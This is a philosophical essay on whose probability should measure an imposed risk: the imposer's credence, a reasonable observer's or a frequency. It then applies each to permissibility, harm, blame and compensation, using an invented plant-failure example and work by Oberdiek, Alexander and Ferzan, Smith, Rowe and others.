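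A defender can answer that on this account the owner already did wrong when he decided not to look. Björnsson and Finlay (2010), in *Metaethical Contextualism Defended*, argue that people who deliberate care about what is at stake, such as lives, and want more information because it helps them protect it. They discuss a case in which ten miners are in one of two flooding shafts. Blocking the shaft they are in saves all ten, blocking the other saves none, and blocking neither saves nine. Someone who thinks the two shafts equally likely should block neither, because he could expect to save only five by picking one. If he could first find out where the miners were, he would save all ten, so by his own credences the information is worth one life. By the same reasoning, the shipowner at 5% had a very strong reason to pay for an overhaul.

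American law also requires this earlier suspicion. In *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), the Supreme Court held that a defendant is wilfully blind only if he believes there is a high probability that a fact exists and takes deliberate steps to avoid learning it. Like recklessness, wilful blindness therefore depends partly on the defendant's own belief.

People do avoid information of this kind, even when it is free. In *Exploiting Moral Wiggle Room* (2007), Dana, Weber and Kuang had participants choose between $6 and $5 for themselves. One group could see that another person would get $1 if they took the $6 and $5 if they took the $5, and 74% took the $5. For a second group, the experimenters hid the other person's payoffs behind a button, and 44% chose not to press it. When the hidden payoffs were the same as the first group's, only 38% took the $5. The groups were small, with 19 choosers in the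 first and 32 in the second.

The defender's answer does not cover people who never suspect a risk. In an example from the Jotwell review, someone builds a ditch that encircles another person, who has an 80% chance of falling in. The builder does not know anyone is there, but would have found out by taking reasonable care. The builder's credences gave no reason to look, and a builder who never considered the question may have had no relevant credence. Mason reports a related objection from the philosopher Michael Zimmerman, that on a fully subjective view an agent with no beliefs about what is best has no obligations.

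### The over-anxious agent

Suppose a rumour leads a woman to believe there is a 5% chance that her wireless router will give the child next door cancer. If her credence determines the size of the risk, she imposes a 5% risk on the child by leaving the router on, and she could make the child safer by taking a sedative that lowered her credence. This conclusion is absurd, and it follows from assuming that the probability that guides the imposer's decisions also measures the danger to other people.

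A defender might say that it would be wrong for her to leave the router on, because someone who accepts what she believes is a 5% chance of giving a child cancer, just to check her email, cares far too little about the child. This seems a fair judgement of her. Mason allows that people sometimes call an act right when they mean only that the agent followed his conscience, even if he was badly misguided. But the child is in no more danger than before the rumour, and the woman needs better information about routers.

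If she asked a physicist how dangerous the router was, the answer "as dangerous as you think it is" would not help her. Mason makes a similar point against W. D. Ross, who held that people should try to do whatever they think is morally most suitable. Someone who sincerely asks for moral advice does not yet know what they think is most suitable.

### What an organisation believes

Most large risks come from organisations, whose members may disagree widely, as NASA's managers and engineers did about the Space Shuttle. If the head of a firm puts the probability of a failure at 0.1%, most of its engineers put it at 3%, and its published safety report gives 1%, it is not obvious what the firm believes.

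A vote settles only yes-or-no questions, but the members could vote on one threshold after another ("Is it above 1%? Above 2%?") and so arrive at the median of their credences. Medians, however, can violate the rules of probability. Suppose three engineers consider three mutually exclusive ways the plant could fail. Each engineer assigns 2.8% to a different one and 0.1% to each of the other two, so all three put the total at 3%. But the median for each way of failing is 0.1%. By majority vote, the firm would believe that the three probabilities were 0.1% each and that their sum was 3%. In *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (2002), List and Pettit proved a related result for yes-or-no judgements: no voting procedure that meets a few modest conditions can guarantee a consistent group view, even if every member is consistent.

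Averaging avoids this problem, since the average for each way of failing is 1% and the total is 3%. But somebody has to decide how much weight to give the head's view against the engineers', and the result can depend on whether the firm averages before or after considering new evidence. Suppose two members put the probability of failure at 1% and 9%, then see evidence that multiplies the odds of failure by ten. Their estimates rise to about 9% and 50%, which average 29%. If they average first, at 5%, and then update on the same evidence, they reach 34%.

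Another approach is to infer the firm's credence from its decisions. Suppose it refuses to spend $1 million on an inspection that would certainly prevent a failure. If it regards a failure as a loss of $500 million, the refusal makes sense only if its credence is below 0.2%. If it counts only the $50 million it would have to pay in damages, the limit is 2%. An outsider who sees only the refusal cannot tell whether the firm thinks the plant is safe or doesn't care much about the neighbours.

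The remaining option is to go by the official statement. This fits Margaret Gilbert's account in *On Social Facts* (1989), on which a group believes something when its members jointly commit to believing it as a body, whatever they think privately. On this account, if the board formally adopts the report's 1%, the firm believes 1%, even if nobody who works there does. Jennifer Lackey objects in *The Epistemology of Groups* (2021) that accounts like this cannot explain group lies. Suppose a tobacco company adopts the position that smoking is harmless to protect its profits, although everyone there knows it is harmful. The company is surely lying, but on Gilbert's account it believes what it says. Lackey's own account requires, among other things, that a significant share of the members with decision-making authority hold the belief themselves.

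Lackey's objection is a good reason not to treat an official figure as the firm's credence. When members disagree as much as they do here, perhaps no single number is the firm's credence, and an outsider would learn more from a list of what each member believes.

### Whether people with a stake estimate risks too low

The party imposing a risk usually gains something by going ahead, so its credence may be too low even when it is sincere. Some of the clearest experimental evidence that a stake changes people's estimates comes from simulated lawsuits. In *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (1995), Babcock, Loewenstein, Issacharoff and colleagues gave pairs of participants the file of a real case in which an injured motorcyclist had sued a driver for $100,000. One played the plaintiff and the other the defendant, and both predicted the judge's award, with a bonus for accuracy. The plaintiffs'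 predictions averaged about $18,600 higher than the defendants' when participants learned their roles before reading the file, and about $6,900 higher when they learned them afterward. The stake apparently affected how they read the evidence. However, the participants were not estimating a physical danger, and the gap does not show which side was further from the truth.

*Wall Street and the Housing Bubble* (Cheng, Raina and Xiong, 2014) traces the personal home purchases and sales of 400 managers who worked in mortgage securities before the 2008 financial crisis and compares them with those of stock analysts and lawyers. Managers who expected house prices to collapse would have sold their homes or put off buying. On average the managers did neither, and some groups of them increased their exposure to housing. This suggests that their optimism was sincere. It doesn't show that their jobs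 caused it, since people already optimistic about housing may have been more likely to take such jobs.

Forecasters may publish a low estimate without believing it. In *Underestimating Costs in Public Works Projects* (2002), Flyvbjerg, Holm and Buhl compared the forecast and actual costs of 258 transport projects. Costs exceeded the forecast in almost nine out of ten projects, and were 28% higher on average. Flyvbjerg and his colleagues argued that honest error could not explain this pattern and that deliberate misrepresentation explained it best. If they are right, the forecasters may have had quite accurate credences about the costs but published lower figures.

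Windschitl and colleagues point out in *The Desirability Bias in Predictions* (2010) that earlier experiments on wishful thinking had produced mixed results, and that most of those supporting it used a single game in which people guess whether a winning card will come up. They suggest that people are often realistic about probabilities but lean towards the outcome they want when they have to guess. Even so, where several parties could each take the same dangerous step, the first to take it is likely to be one that underestimated the risk, whether or not any of them is biased.

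## The credence of a reasonable observer

The driver with the bad brakes and Clifford's shipowner were both sincere, but a competent stranger with their evidence would have put the probability of disaster much higher. Lawyers and philosophers who want a standard between the imposer's own belief and the facts usually appeal to such a stranger, the reasonable person. They then have to say who this person is, and the probability can change a great deal depending on their answer.

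### Oberdiek's middle way

John Oberdiek objects that belief-relative accounts excuse careless people. He thinks frequency-based accounts have the opposite problem, and the Jotwell review quotes him calling them "suitably normative but insufficiently practical". Under them, a careless driver is at fault whatever he believes, but applying them requires choosing a reference class, and the facts don't determine which one to choose.

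The description of an act can matter as much as the reference class. Described as pushing a passenger onto a subway train, an employee's act hardly endangers a person standing far down the platform. The same push can also be described as pushing a passenger carrying dynamite, which endangers everyone within range of the blast.

Oberdiek's remedy is to choose the description on moral grounds, as the title of the second chapter of *Imposing Risk*, "Moralizing risk", suggests.

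1. To say how large a risk is, someone has to describe the act and its circumstances, and the facts alone do not select a description.
2. The choice affects two parties. A mild description favours the imposer, and a grave one favours the people exposed.
3. The imposer therefore owes the exposed people a description that each side could justify to the other. Oberdiek calls this "epistemic contractualism". (Contractualists hold that an act is wrong if any principle permitting it is one that somebody could reasonably reject.)
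4. A description based on the imposer's own beliefs protects the exposed people too little. A description based on all the facts asks too much of the imposer, who cannot know them.
5. Both sides can accept a description based on the evidence that a reasonable person would have in the imposer's position.

Perry, in *Risk, Harm, Interests, Rights*, also denies that ordinary facts or scientific knowledge can settle how large a risk one person has imposed on another. Step 5 is more open to dispute, because two parties might each be able to justify several descriptions to the other.

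On this account, people who impose risks must also take reasonable care to find out the relevant facts before they act. The builder whose ditch encircled a stranger cannot excuse himself by saying he didn't know anyone was there. But Oberdiek thinks moral rules should guide action, so they cannot require people to discover facts they have no way of discovering.

How far an inquiry should go also depends on a probability. Suppose nobody has inspected the new plant's welds. Cracks occur in 10% of plants that start up safely and in 40% of those that fail, a failure would do $500 million of damage, and a cheap repair would prevent any failure in a cracked plant. The observer puts the probability of failure at 1%, which implies a 0.4% chance that the plant is cracked and will fail, so an inspection is worth about $2 million. The managers put the probability at 0.1%, so for them it is worth about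 $200,000. If the inspection costs $1 million, it is worth doing by the observer's figure but not by the managers'. We therefore have to decide whose probability determines whether to inquire before we can say what a reasonable inquiry would uncover. If it were the imposer's own, the careless optimist would escape again, so Oberdiek presumably needs the reasonable person at this stage too.

Oberdiek adds that people who impose risks must give them "their gravest characterization", so that potential victims can accept it. A mine owner in West Virginia should consider the risk that coal miners face, not the lower risk for everyone who lives in coal country. According to the Jotwell review, it is unclear where this stops, since inattentive miners and miners who are already ill face a higher risk still. The review also argues that people may not divide neatly into those who impose risks and those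 who bear them, since most drivers do both.

The rule also leads to uncalibrated forecasts, because a forecaster who always takes the highest of several defensible rates will tend to overestimate the risk. A strict limit on acceptable risk can protect the exposed people without distorting the estimate.

Writers disagree about whether to call Oberdiek's standard subjective or objective, a dispute that the term "evidence-relative" avoids. Rowe, in *Can a Risk of Harm Itself Be a Harm?*, classes it as subjective because it refers to the evidence a reasonable person would use. A lawyer might well call it objective because it ignores what the person imposing the risk thinks.

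### Four blanks to fill in

Nobody can get a probability from the phrase "reasonable observer" without first specifying the observer's evidence, priors, expertise and time. One can read an AI developer's risk report as stating what a "reasonable evaluator" would believe, but someone still has to specify the same four things for that evaluator.

The plant example shows how much they matter. Write d for the probability that the test misses whatever makes plants of the new type fail. After a pass, the odds of failure are:

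prior odds × (d + (1 − d)/20)

The original observer had a prior of 2% and a d of 9/19, which gave 1%. The table changes one blank at a time.

| Blank | How someone fills it in | Probability of an injurious failure |
|---|---|---|
| None | The original observer, with the firm's evidence | 1.0% |
| Evidence | Public records of similar start-ups, without the test result | 2.0% |
| Evidence | The firm's evidence, plus a cracked weld that an inspection would find | 3.9% |
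| Evidence | All of that, plus a supplier's knowledge that the test gauge was stuck | 7.5% |
| Priors | 1% before the test | 0.5% |
| Priors | 3% before the test | 1.5% |
| Expertise | A specialist who trusts the test (d = 1/10) | 0.3% |
| Expertise | A specialist who distrusts it (d = 9/10) | 1.8% |
| Time | A month with the drawings, long enough to see that the test never loads the weakest joint (d = 1) | 2.0% |

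The highest figure is about 25 times the lowest, whereas the frequency, the observer's probability and the managers' credence in the original example differed by at most a factor of 20. A firm that promises only to report "what a reasonable observer would believe" can therefore choose from a wide range of figures.

If the observer has only the firm's own evidence, the firm gains by not looking for cracks. If the observer has only public evidence, the firm can lower the risk estimate by publishing the pass and not disclosing the weld. An alert observer would take the silence as a bad sign but would have to guess how bad.

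Basing the estimate on the evidence that a reasonable inquiry would yield removes both incentives, but perhaps nobody will know the figure until someone makes the inquiry. Before the inspection there is about a 10% chance of finding a crack, which would raise the probability of failure to 3.9%, and a 90% chance of finding none, which would lower it to 0.7%. The weighted average is still 1%, so anyone can honestly report only that the risk is 1% and that an inspection would change the figure.

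The most inclusive choice is to assume the reasonable observer knows everything that anyone knows. Workers at the plant would want a risk estimate based on all of that knowledge, but the managers cannot act on a fact about a gauge that only the supplier knows.

The records contain the 2% rate but do not show that it is the right prior. One observer might start at 1% because they think the industry has become safer since most of those start-ups. Another might start at 3% because they give some weight to the worse record of new designs in general.

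Expertise is hard to separate from evidence, because experts know facts that other people don't. In Johnson's example from American search law, a police officer who smells patchouli oil in a car has more reason to suspect drugs only if she knows that traffickers use it to hide the smell of marijuana. He also compares soaking someone in kerosene in 1853, when the product was new, and in 1883. The physical danger was the same in both years, but by 1883 kerosene's toxicity was common knowledge, so a reasonable observer would have put the probability of harm higher.

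As the two specialists in the table show, more expertise can raise or lower the estimate. It can also make the observer less independent, because the people who know a new type of plant best may all work for the firm that designed it.

An observer who has to decide by tonight may reasonably give a different figure from one who can report next month, even with the same evidence. The drawings were in the file from the start, so a month's study only helps the observer notice something the evidence already implied. Standard Bayesian theory does not account for this, because it assumes that people immediately see every logical consequence of what they know, which real observers do not.

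### Is the choice of observer arbitrary?

Larry Alexander and Kimberly Ferzan, two theorists of criminal law, deny that there is a principled way to specify the reasonable observer. In *Crime and Culpability* (2009), written with Stephen Morse, they imagine a man who drops a bowling ball from a roof to test gravity. He believes he is putting people below in extreme danger. His friend thinks the danger is even greater. The doorman would put it slightly lower, and a window washer with a better view knows that very few people are below. Alexander and Ferzan say it would be arbitrary to select one of these bystanders to determine the "objective" risk.

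As the example illustrates, only an observer who lacks some of the facts can arrive at a probability between 0 and 1, and nothing in the world determines which facts that observer should lack. Apart from omniscience, the agent's own view is the only one that nobody had to invent. Alexander and Ferzan therefore conclude that criminal liability should depend on the agent's own estimate of the risk, and that objective risk is "illusory".

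Johnson explains why the reasonable-person standard is especially hard to apply to probabilities. Lawyers usually take a set of facts or beliefs as given and ask what a reasonable person would do about them. To get a probability, they must also decide what the reasonable person knows or believes. It is not obvious, for example, how much such a person knows about the dangers of the breed of dog that killed Marjorie Knoller's neighbour. Alexander had earlier called the construct "indeterminate through and through", and in *Against Negligence Liability*, Ferzan and Alexander (2011) again argue that it is arbitrary.

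Kenneth Simons, in *Retributivism Refined—or Run Amok?*, replies that one candidate is missing, the reasonable person in the actor's position. This person has the same view from the roof as the man with the ball and reasons well from it. The doorman and the window washer are then irrelevant because they have different evidence. The friend is irrelevant too, unless the friend is the one reasoning well. Simons's reply specifies whose evidence counts, but it leaves open how much a reasonable person on a roof knows about crowds at that hour.

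Johnson's own proposal, to use the facts that the actor knew, has a similar strength and a similar gap. When American courts decide whether the police had grounds for a search, they ask how probable a crime was on the facts known to the officer, not how confident the officer felt. This answers one part of the argument well, because it shows that we can adopt someone's standpoint without adopting their estimate, even if every probability needs a standpoint. But Johnson relies on common experience to get from the known facts to a probability, and someone still has to say what common experience includes.

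The agent's own view is also less definite than the objection assumes. Alexander and Ferzan treat a driver who runs a red light with only a vague sense that it is dangerous as aware of whatever specific risks she would name if she thought about it for a second. Simons doubts that there is always a fact about what she would name. She might have in mind killing a pedestrian or denting a parked car.

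He then supposes that she puts the chance of hitting a pedestrian at 10%, and the chance that a pedestrian she hits will suffer serious injury at 20%. The probability of a serious injury is then 2%, but someone who wrongly adds the two numbers will get 30%. If she has never combined them, she may have no credence in a serious injury until a theorist decides how to complete her reasoning. Theorists who fall back on the agent's own view therefore also have to fill in missing credences.

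The choice need not be arbitrary, because the purpose of an estimate can supply a reason for it. A pedestrian who wants to know whether it is safe to walk past the building should ask the window washer, while a court deciding whether to punish the man should consider what he could see. Alexander and Ferzan are writing about punishment, where their view is more plausible. In another of their examples, two parents leave a small child in a filling bath, go down to greet their dinner guests and forget about the child. Alexander and Ferzan argue that the parents do not deserve punishment because they had no power to bring the thought back, but even if that is right, it does not show that the child was safe.

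The objection succeeds against anyone who believes in a single reasonable observer for all purposes. It does not make every way of specifying the observer equally good, and in extreme cases the details hardly matter. For example, no competent person who had read the garages' letters about the bad brakes would give a probability close to the driver's own.

### When reasonable observers disagree

If we specify the evidence, the expertise and the time but allow any prior that a competent person could hold, reasonable observers will disagree. Defenders of the Uniqueness Thesis would say that at most one of them has read the evidence correctly. Richard Pettigrew argues for the opposite view in *Epistemic Risk and the Demands of Rationality* (2022), starting from William James's remark that people have two aims, to know the truth and to avoid error. Babic (2025) explains in a review of the book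 that these aims compete, because someone who refuses to believe anything makes no mistakes but learns nothing. Pettigrew thinks people may reasonably weigh the aims differently and so may start from different priors.

For the plant, suppose competent observers have priors between 1% and 3% and values of d between 1/4 and 3/4. After the pass, their probabilities of failure run from 0.3% to 2.3%. An author could report a single best credence, the range, or the whole set of credences.

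A single figure, such as 1%, is the easiest to use because a reader can compare it with a limit or multiply it by the expected damage. But the figure looks the same whether the observers all agree or disagree by a factor of eight. A regulator who knew about the disagreement might ask for another test before the start-up.

The range shows how much the observers disagree. No probability attaches to it, so it is not a confidence interval, and it covers only the observers whom somebody has judged competent. It also omits how the observers' figures for different events are related. Suppose an older plant passed the same test. The observers agree on priors of 2% for the new plant and 1% for the old one, and disagree only about d, which is the same for both. The ranges are then 0.6% to 1.5% for the new plant and 0.3% to 0.8% for the old one. The ranges overlap, so a reader who sees only them cannot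 tell which plant is riskier, although every observer thinks the new plant is about twice as likely to fail.

A set of credences preserves this information because it records each observer's probabilities for both plants together. Each observer can also update by Bayes' theorem when new evidence arrives. But somebody still has to decide which observers belong in the set. If every prior strictly between 0 and 1 counts as reasonable, no amount of ordinary evidence will narrow the set. Whatever the likelihood ratio, for any probability in that range, some observer will have started with a prior that updates to it.

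Sets of credences also make decisions harder. In *Subjective Probabilities Should Be Sharp* (2010), Adam Elga describes two bets on the same claim. The first loses $10 if the claim is true and wins $15 if it is false, and the second does the reverse. Anyone who takes both is certain to gain $5. Suppose a person's set of credences in the claim runs from 10% to 80%. At 80% the first bet has an expected loss of $5, and at 10% the second has an expected loss of $7.50. If these expected losses make it permissible to refuse each bet, the person may refuse both and miss a certain gain. Elga concludes that rational people have precise credences. One could reply that someone who knows both bets are coming should consider them together, since the pair gains $5 whichever credence in the set is used. In any case, an author who reports a set is describing a disagreement for other people, who can still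 settle on one figure when they have to act.

The best form depends on the decision. If the legal limit for the plant were 5%, the range would be enough, because every observer's probability is below it. To choose between the two plants, a reader needs the set, or at least a statement that all the observers rank them the same way. Seismic hazard studies come close to publishing a weighted set, meant to represent the views of the informed technical community.

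### What lay people mean by "reasonable"

*The Empirical Reasonable Person* (Jaeger, 2021) reports four experiments on how members of the public understand the phrase "reasonable person". Online participants in the United States acted as jurors in invented negligence cases. Jaeger tested whether they judged a defendant by what other people do or by whether a precaution was worth its cost. The cost test is the Hand formula, named after the judge Learned Hand, which requires a precaution if it costs less than the probability of the harm multiplied by the size of the loss. The weld inspection above uses much the same reasoning.

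In the first experiment, 99 participants each decided four cases in which a company had not taken a precaution that would have prevented an injury. In one case, a transport firm had not bought trucks with reinforced sides. Jaeger told participants that either 10% or 90% of others in the firm's position would have bought them. He also said the trucks would save society an expected $50,000 and cost either $25,000 or $75,000 extra. Across the four cases, participants found the company negligent 77% of the time when 90% of others would have taken the precaution, and 49% when 10% would have. The cost had no significant effect.

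The contrast between 10% and 90% may have been more striking than the contrast in costs, so Jaeger repeated the experiment with 111 people and made the precaution cost either nine times the expected loss or one-ninth of it. The proportion of others who would have acted differently still affected the verdicts, with 77% finding negligence against 59%, while the cost still made no difference.

The other two experiments tested whether "what others do" means what the average person does or what the most careful people do. If participants had the average in mind, verdicts of negligence should jump once about half of other people would have taken the precaution. If they had the most careful people in mind, the jump should come at around 10%. Jaeger gave 60 participants cases in which 0%, 10%, 25%, 50% or 90% of others would have taken the precaution. He found no clear jump, and verdicts of negligence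 seemed to rise fairly steadily with the proportion. He then gave 53 participants cases about individuals who had failed to see, hear, remember or react in time, or had made a bad decision. The verdicts of 18 participants fitted the average standard, those of 4 fitted the more demanding one, and those of the other 31 fitted neither.

Common practice only partly explained participants' judgments. Across all four experiments, they still found the defendant negligent about half the time when only 10% of people would have avoided the injury. In the first experiment, 42% found the company negligent even when it had followed common practice and the precaution was not worth its cost. Training may also matter, since nearly all the students in a small law and economics class applied the cost test when Jaeger tried out the first experiment on them.

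The samples were small and participants judged conduct rather than probabilities, so the experiments are only indirect evidence of how people would understand "the risk as a reasonable person sees it". They do suggest a likely misunderstanding of the phrase. Suppose every firm in the industry trusts the start-up test as much as these managers do. A reader who takes "reasonable" to mean roughly "normal for people in that position" could then accept 0.1% as the reasonable estimate, when an author who meant a competent and impartial judge would have said 1%.

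## Which probability fixes permissibility, harm and blame

Even if the new plant starts up safely, its neighbours can ask whether the firm was permitted to start it, whether exposure to the risk harmed them, and how much blame the managers deserve. The managers' 0.1%, the observer's 1% and the 2% from the records might each suit one of these questions and mislead on another.

### Complaints and the chance of harm

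Contractualists judge an act by the complaints individuals could make against it, considered one person at a time. If the act might harm someone, they must decide how much to discount her complaint for the chance that it won't.

*Ex ante* contractualists discount each person's complaint by the probability, before the act, that the act will harm her. *Ex post* contractualists look at how people end up, so if somebody will die, that person's complaint counts in full. *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk* argues that both camps fail to distinguish between kinds of risk. It proposes "objective ex ante contractualism", which discounts complaints by objective risk (roughly, the chance a person really runs) instead of epistemic risk (the probability given what somebody knows).

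A hypothetical vaccination programme shows where the views differ. A million people receive a vaccine that spares each a week of illness, and the health authority estimates that each person has a one in a million probability of dying from the vaccine. In one version, death depends on a truly random event in the body, so everyone has the same chance of dying. In the other, the vaccine is certain to kill the one person who has a rare gene, and nobody knows who that is.

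| View | Complaint about death: random event | Complaint about death: hidden gene |
|---|---|---|
| Ex ante, epistemic risk | Everyone's, discounted to one millionth | Everyone's, discounted to one millionth |
| Ex ante, objective risk | Everyone's, discounted to one millionth | The carrier's, in full |
| Ex post | In full, for anyone who will die | The carrier's, in full |

Both programmes are permissible on the epistemic view, because avoiding a week in bed is worth a one-in-a-million chance of death. On the objective view, only the first is permissible, because the carrier's complaint is stronger than anyone's complaint about a week of illness.

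The authority knows that one of the million is a carrier, and therefore that somebody has an undiscounted complaint. This answers the objection that it cannot act on an objective risk it cannot see, just as Jill could not choose the cure without knowing which drug it was. Determinism is a more serious difficulty. If everything that will happen in each body is already settled, and settled outcomes have no chances strictly between 0 and 1, the random version of the programme cannot exist. Everyone's objective risk is then 0 or 1, and the objective view forbids whatever the ex post view forbids.

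The epistemic view is also incomplete unless it specifies whose knowledge sets the discount. If a cheap test would identify the carrier and the authority hasn't used it, the one-in-a-million figure partly reflects the authority's neglect.

Some contractualists reject discounting altogether. *On Ex Ante Contractualism* argues that the ex ante view has far-reaching implications that contractualists would find very hard to accept, and that they should adopt an ex post approach. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* (Endörfer 2025) argues that the choice between the ex ante and ex post approaches also determines what we owe to people who, through no fault of their own, suffer severe harm from useful activities such as driving.

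### Risk as abnormality

All these views measure risk by probability. Martin Smith (2024) argues in *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right against Risk Imposition* that probability is the wrong measure for some moral purposes.

He imagines that A plays Russian roulette on B, who is asleep, and the gun does not fire. B is unhurt, but A seems to have violated his rights. A right against any risk would be too broad, since A also creates a tiny risk of a fatal fire by making toast next door. Limiting the right to risks above some threshold, say 1 in 500,000, would avoid this problem but create another. Suppose A picks his gun at random from 100,000 six-chamber revolvers, only one of which holds a bullet. The probability that B dies is now 1 in 600,000, below the threshold, yet a bystander would still be entitled to stop A by force. With enough revolvers, the game would be less likely to kill B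 than making toast would be.

The philosopher David McCarthy suggested that the two acts differ because the roulette player intends to impose a risk and the person making toast does not. Smith replies with a case in which A's toaster is broken and somebody offers him a slice of toast if he plays roulette on B. A now wants only the toast, but what he does is hardly any better.

Smith's own explanation uses *normic* risk, which depends on how abnormal the harm would be. An outcome is more abnormal the more it needs a special explanation beyond the act itself. If the gun kills B, the death needs no special explanation, because the bullet had to be in some chamber. If the toast kills B, people will want to know about the wiring, the gas supply and why A didn't raise the alarm.

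Smith ranks possible worlds by how normal they are, with the most normal at rank 0. The abnormality of a harm is the rank of the most normal worlds in which the act causes the harm, minus the rank of the most normal worlds in which the act takes place. This is 0 for Russian roulette, however many revolvers there are, and much higher for toast. He proposes that people have a right that others not expose them to harms whose abnormality is below some threshold.

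He only sketches why people would have such a right. A is fully responsible if the gun kills B, but if the toast kills B, some of the responsibility lies with things A neither knew about nor controlled, such as faulty wiring.

The proposal also changes how risks to groups compare with risks to individuals. In a case that Smith takes from McCarthy, A can dump a toxic chemical in a pond, with a 1 in 1,000 chance of harming his neighbour, or in a river, with a one-in-a-million chance of harming each of a million people downstream. If those chances are independent, dumping in the river has a more than 60% chance of harming somebody. But if a risk violates a person's rights only when that person's chance of harm exceeds a threshold between one in a million and 1 in 1,000, only dumping in the pond violates anyone's rights.

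This cannot happen with normic risk. If it would be normal for someone in the group to be harmed, it must be normal for at least one particular member to be harmed. When exposure downstream normally varies and is sometimes high enough to injure, dumping in the river violates a million people's rights.

But suppose a high fence and penalties for trespassing keep people away from the river. An injury downstream would now need a special explanation, so A might violate nobody's rights by using the river, even if the chance of harming somebody were still above 60%. Smith accepts this result and says that anyone who thinks using the river is always worse should stop trying to derive that judgment from individual rights alone.

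Industrial risks create a similar problem. After a serious accident, investigators nearly always look for a special cause, such as a cracked weld or a stuck gauge, so a failure at the plant could count as abnormal even if 20% of such start-ups failed. A purely normic right would then give the neighbours very little protection. Smith mentions the option of two rights, one against probable harms and one against normal ones. That would cover the plant, but we would again have to decide whose probability to use. Smith favours the probability that the evidence supports.

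### Whether exposure is itself a harm

In tort law (the law of civil wrongs), people can generally recover compensation only if they have suffered a loss or harm, so it matters whether exposure to a risk counts as one. According to *When the Risk of Harm Harms* (Placani, 2017), Perry argued in 2007 that a risk of harm might be a wrong but cannot be a harm. Perry also thinks that the size of the risk A imposes on B depends on what someone in A's position ought to have known. If so, the risk is partly a judgement about A, so it would be odd to count it as a harm that B suffers.

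Both sides of this debate use the legal philosopher Joel Feinberg's definition of a harm as a setback to someone's legitimate interests, such as health. They focus on pure risks, where no injury follows and the exposed person never finds out. Rowe argues that such a risk is not a harm, whether "risk" is read subjectively or objectively.

Rowe illustrates the subjective reading with a case in which Beth aims a six-shooter at Adam, who hasn't noticed her. She reasonably believes that one chamber holds a bullet, but she has loaded a blank by mistake. When she pulls the trigger, her credence that she will kill Adam is 1/6, although the gun cannot hurt him. This risk exists only in Beth's mind, and Rowe says a credence cannot set back Adam's interests.

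Rowe tests the objective reading with a case in which Beth has a machine that draws one of twenty lottery balls and shoots Adam if it draws number 13. Suppose it draws a different ball. Rowe asks when the harm began. There is no risk before Beth switches the machine on, and the outcome is settled once the ball is drawn, so the harm could only begin while the balls are spinning. But suppose a perfect predictor already knows that 13 will not come up. Someone who knew this and was looking after Adam's interests would pay nothing to stop the machine, so the spinning balls are no worse for him than an empty gun.

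Defenders of the harm claim have tried to name an interest that the risk sets back. Oberdiek points to the interest in having safe options, which someone sets back by laying a trap on your path. Rowe accepts that a trap makes the path unsafe but denies that the imposer's belief can make it unsafe.

Placani appeals to dignity, but her argument covers only people who intentionally increase the chance of harm to someone who has not consented, and who do so in order to harm them. Rowe replies that Beth insults Adam's dignity just as much when the gun holds a blank, so the insult comes from her act and does not require any real chance of injury. Rowe seems right, and Placani's argument would not cover the plant's neighbours anyway, because the managers are not trying to hurt anyone.

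In *How a pure risk of harm can itself be a harm*, Stefánsson concedes that Rowe's objections work well against both credences and frequencies in a deterministic world. He defends the claim that a pure risk of harm can be a harm by using a different kind of probability, the degree of belief of an ideal reasoner who is as well informed about the relevant facts as possible. Perhaps nobody holds this belief, but the facts determine what it would be, much as they determine the temperature. Stefánsson says a hidden heart condition can set back a runner's interest in safety even if it never causes an attack, just as a heatwave can make running unsafe for her whether or not she has looked at a thermometer.

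On this account, Beth begins to harm Adam when she presses the start button. If a perfect predictor can know that 13 will not come up, the ideal reasoner would know it too. Then the probability was zero all along, so Adam faced no risk and the case cannot show that pure risks are harmless.

This reply depends heavily on what it is possible to know. By definition, no injury follows a pure risk. If someone could in principle foresee every outcome, the ideal reasoner would therefore put the probability of injury at zero, and there would be no pure risks to harm anyone. Stefánsson therefore needs some limit on what even an ideal reasoner can know, including in a deterministic world. For the plant, one could imagine an inspector who examines every weld with today's instruments, or one with instruments that nobody has invented yet. They would assign different probabilities, so the harm to the neighbours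 would depend on which inspector sets the standard. Specifying the reasonable observer's evidence raises the same problem, though the ideal reasoner's evidence is as complete as it can be.

### Paying for a risk

The neighbours may be able to claim compensation even if Rowe is right. Handfield and Pisciotta's *Is the Risk–Liability Theory Compatible with Negligence Law?* defends McCarthy's theory that people have a right not to have others impose risks on them, and that anyone who infringes this right owes compensation, even if no injury follows.

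McCarthy describes several ways to compensate people for exposing them to risk. Under the *direct payment* rule, someone who exposes you to a 1 in 10 chance of losing $100 owes you $10 now. Under the *natural lottery* rule, they owe you nothing now but must pay in full if the loss occurs. Neither rule leaves your prospects worse, and the second outwardly resembles ordinary negligence law.

Under direct payment, the amount a firm owes depends on whose probability is used. Suppose that a failure at the plant would do $1 million of damage to one neighbour. The firm would owe her $1,000 by the managers' credence, $10,000 by the observer's figure and $20,000 by the frequency in the records. If the managers' credence counted, careless optimism would save the firm money. The natural lottery rule requires no probability, only a finding about who caused the injury, which Handfield and Pisciotta give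 as a practical reason to prefer it in most cases.

A promise to pay later is worth little, however, if the victim will be dead or the firm bankrupt. In McCarthy's example, a hospital accidentally exposes a visitor to radiation that slightly raises her chance of an incurable cancer. No sum would compensate her if she developed the cancer, so it may be better to pay her for the risk straight away.

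A third rule, *risk proportionality*, uses frequencies to set compensation. Suppose a firm exposes a large population to a carcinogen that raises each person's chance of cancer from 10% to 15%. The firm will have caused about a third of the cancers, but no patient can show that hers is one of them. Under this rule, the firm pays each patient a third of her loss. Over a large group, these payments add up to roughly the loss the firm caused, even though we can infer little from the one-third figure about what caused any one cancer.

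### Blame and the size of the risk

*Risk and Blameworthiness by Degree* (Placani and Broadhead, 2021) raises two problems for the seemingly obvious idea that, all else equal, someone who knowingly imposes a larger risk without justification deserves more blame. In the paper's example, Rob fires a ten-chamber pistol at Anne. He seems more to blame if it holds five bullets than if it holds one, because her chance of being hit is 50% instead of 10%.

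One problem is the choice of reference class. John holds a knife to the throat of Mary, who is 34, has haemophilia and is an expert in jujitsu. The probability of serious injury is high among haemophiliacs, lower among women of 34 and lowest among jujitsu experts. It would be absurd to say that John is more or less to blame depending on which class is used.

Placani and Broadhead suggest that blame might instead depend on how large a risk John believes he is imposing. A judge can also ask whether his belief was reasonable given his evidence. The haemophilia does not count against John if a reasonable person could not have known about it. Placani and Broadhead warn that the reference class problem may return if such beliefs rest on frequencies. The problem is less serious for blame, though, because a judge can assess how large a risk John was willing to impose without deciding which class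 was right.

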